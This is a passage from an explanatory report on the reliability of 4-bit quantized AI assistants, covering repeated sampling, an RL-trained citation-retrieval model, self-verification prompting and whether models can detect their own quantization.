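Asking the same question repeatedly should work well for finding the close choices that 4-bit rounding can reverse, because a model with two nearly equal options will often switch between them. It can't find an error that the model makes every time. If the manufacturer fine-tuned the assistant on an old manual that gave 800 hours, all ten answers might give that figure. The manufacturer could also ask for the source ten times and see whether the title changes, but neither study tried this with citations.

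The method needs no labeled answers, so it can be moved to a new field without retraining. It was tested on general knowledge, reading comprehension and simple arithmetic questions, so how well it would work in a new field is uncertain. Most of the added computation comes from generating ten answers instead of one. The remaining calculation takes only 6 to 10 milliseconds per question.

### Finding a better source

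After an alarm, the assistant has to find the service manual to repair the citation and give the technician a usable reference. In *AttriCite*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for a similar task with scientific papers. The model receives a passage with a citation removed and searches the database Semantic Scholar for the paper that the author cited. It can take up to five actions, such as searching, inspecting a paper or making its choice.

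They trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on 350 passages. The model scored 1 if it chose the author's paper and 0 otherwise. The table gives percentages for 299 new passages, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Target appeared in the search results | Chosen when it appeared | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.64 | 84.22 | 49.39 |
| AttriCite | 68.12 | 87.73 | 59.75 |

The overall score is the product of the other two scores. Better searching alone would have raised it to 57.4%, so most of the gain came from finding the paper rather than recognizing it. AttriCite was trained only on computer science, but it also outperformed the original model on 143 biomedical passages, scoring 54.08% compared with 42.89%.

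Among larger models without this training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (about 20 billion weights) found 49.72% of the computer science papers, hardly more than the original Qwen3-4B, and Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) found 72.02%. Stored at 4 bits, Gemma 4 would need about 16 GB, twice as much as AttriCite at 16 bits, but Choi and colleagues did not compare models at different precisions.

AttriCite can select only a paper that its search returned, so it can't cite one that doesn't exist. It can still select a paper that doesn't support the passage, because the reward depends on which paper the author cited, not on what the paper contains. The test left out passages whose cited paper a simple search couldn't find, so the success rate in ordinary use would probably be lower.

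This kind of repair could make the technician's answer worse if used carelessly. A search for a source containing "800 hours" might find the manual for a different pump, which would give the false answer a more convincing citation. The assistant should therefore check that the new source supports the answer before citing it.

### Having the model check its own work

A simpler fix is to ask the quantized model to check its own answer. In *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification*, Adeseye, Isoaho and Adeseye (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B extract themes and supporting quotations from 82 interviews about privacy at work. In a second prompt, they told the model to remove anything the transcript didn't support, and they repeated the process if it found errors. The table gives the share of unsupported statements for the 49 interviews with people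 who weren't privacy experts.

| Version | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Q8_0 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Q4_K_M | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| NF4 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Q2_K | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The method increased the running time by 34.7%. It helped the 16-bit model almost as much as the 4-bit ones, so it seems to reduce unsupported statements in general rather than specifically correct rounding errors. The second prompt is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the Q4_K_M version missed 30% of the important keywords without the method and 15% with it, and deleting statements can't recover missed keywords. The repeated extraction or a better first prompt may have helped.

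The figures need independent confirmation. In all eleven versions of the model, the rate without the method is exactly 0.20 higher for non-experts than for experts, and with the method it is exactly 0.08 higher. Separate measurements would hardly ever give such constant differences, and Adeseye and colleagues don't explain the pattern.

This result also conflicts with the HallDetect experiment, in which the same Llama model in the same Q4_K_M format was a poor judge of news summaries. Checking a list of themes against a transcript may be easier, but an organization should test a 4-bit model as a judge before relying on it. In principle, the second prompt could catch false statements and misattributions if it included the cited documents. Adeseye and colleagues did not test citations, and without those documents a model may well approve a reference it invented.

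### Models that can't tell they are quantized

An assistant could warn its users more often if it could tell that rounding had damaged it. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tested whether four models of 8 to 32 billion weights could detect their own quantization. They asked each model whether anything was wrong with it, whether it was quantized, and how many bits its weights had, using 240 variations of the questions. The 8-bit models answered much like the 16-bit ones. Some 4-bit models reported quantization more often, but the answers varied widely between quantization methods. Showing the models their own earlier text did not help consistently.

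The text of an answer contains few clues to whether a 4-bit model wrote it. A classifier that read answers from 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of a model identified the right version a little under 40% of the time (chance was 33%). After further training, a model could pick out the 4-bit answer more than 85% of the time when it saw answers from all three versions together, but it identified the precision only about 38% of the time when it saw a single answer. A user who reads one answer would presumably do no better.

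The hidden states, by contrast, differ clearly between precisions. A linear probe on the hidden state at a question's last token identified the precision almost perfectly, starting at the first quantized layer. Izawa and colleagues then trained a LoRA adapter that let the models report their precision, but it failed with quantization methods it hadn't seen in training, and even with a different block size for the same method. A truth probe trained on a 16-bit model might fail on the 4-bit version for a similar reason, so it would be safer to train and test the probe on the exact model file the organization plans to use.

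The developer already knows the precision and can display it to users or include it in the model's instructions. The technician would then know that the assistant runs at 4 bits, but not whether rounding changed the answer "every 800 hours".
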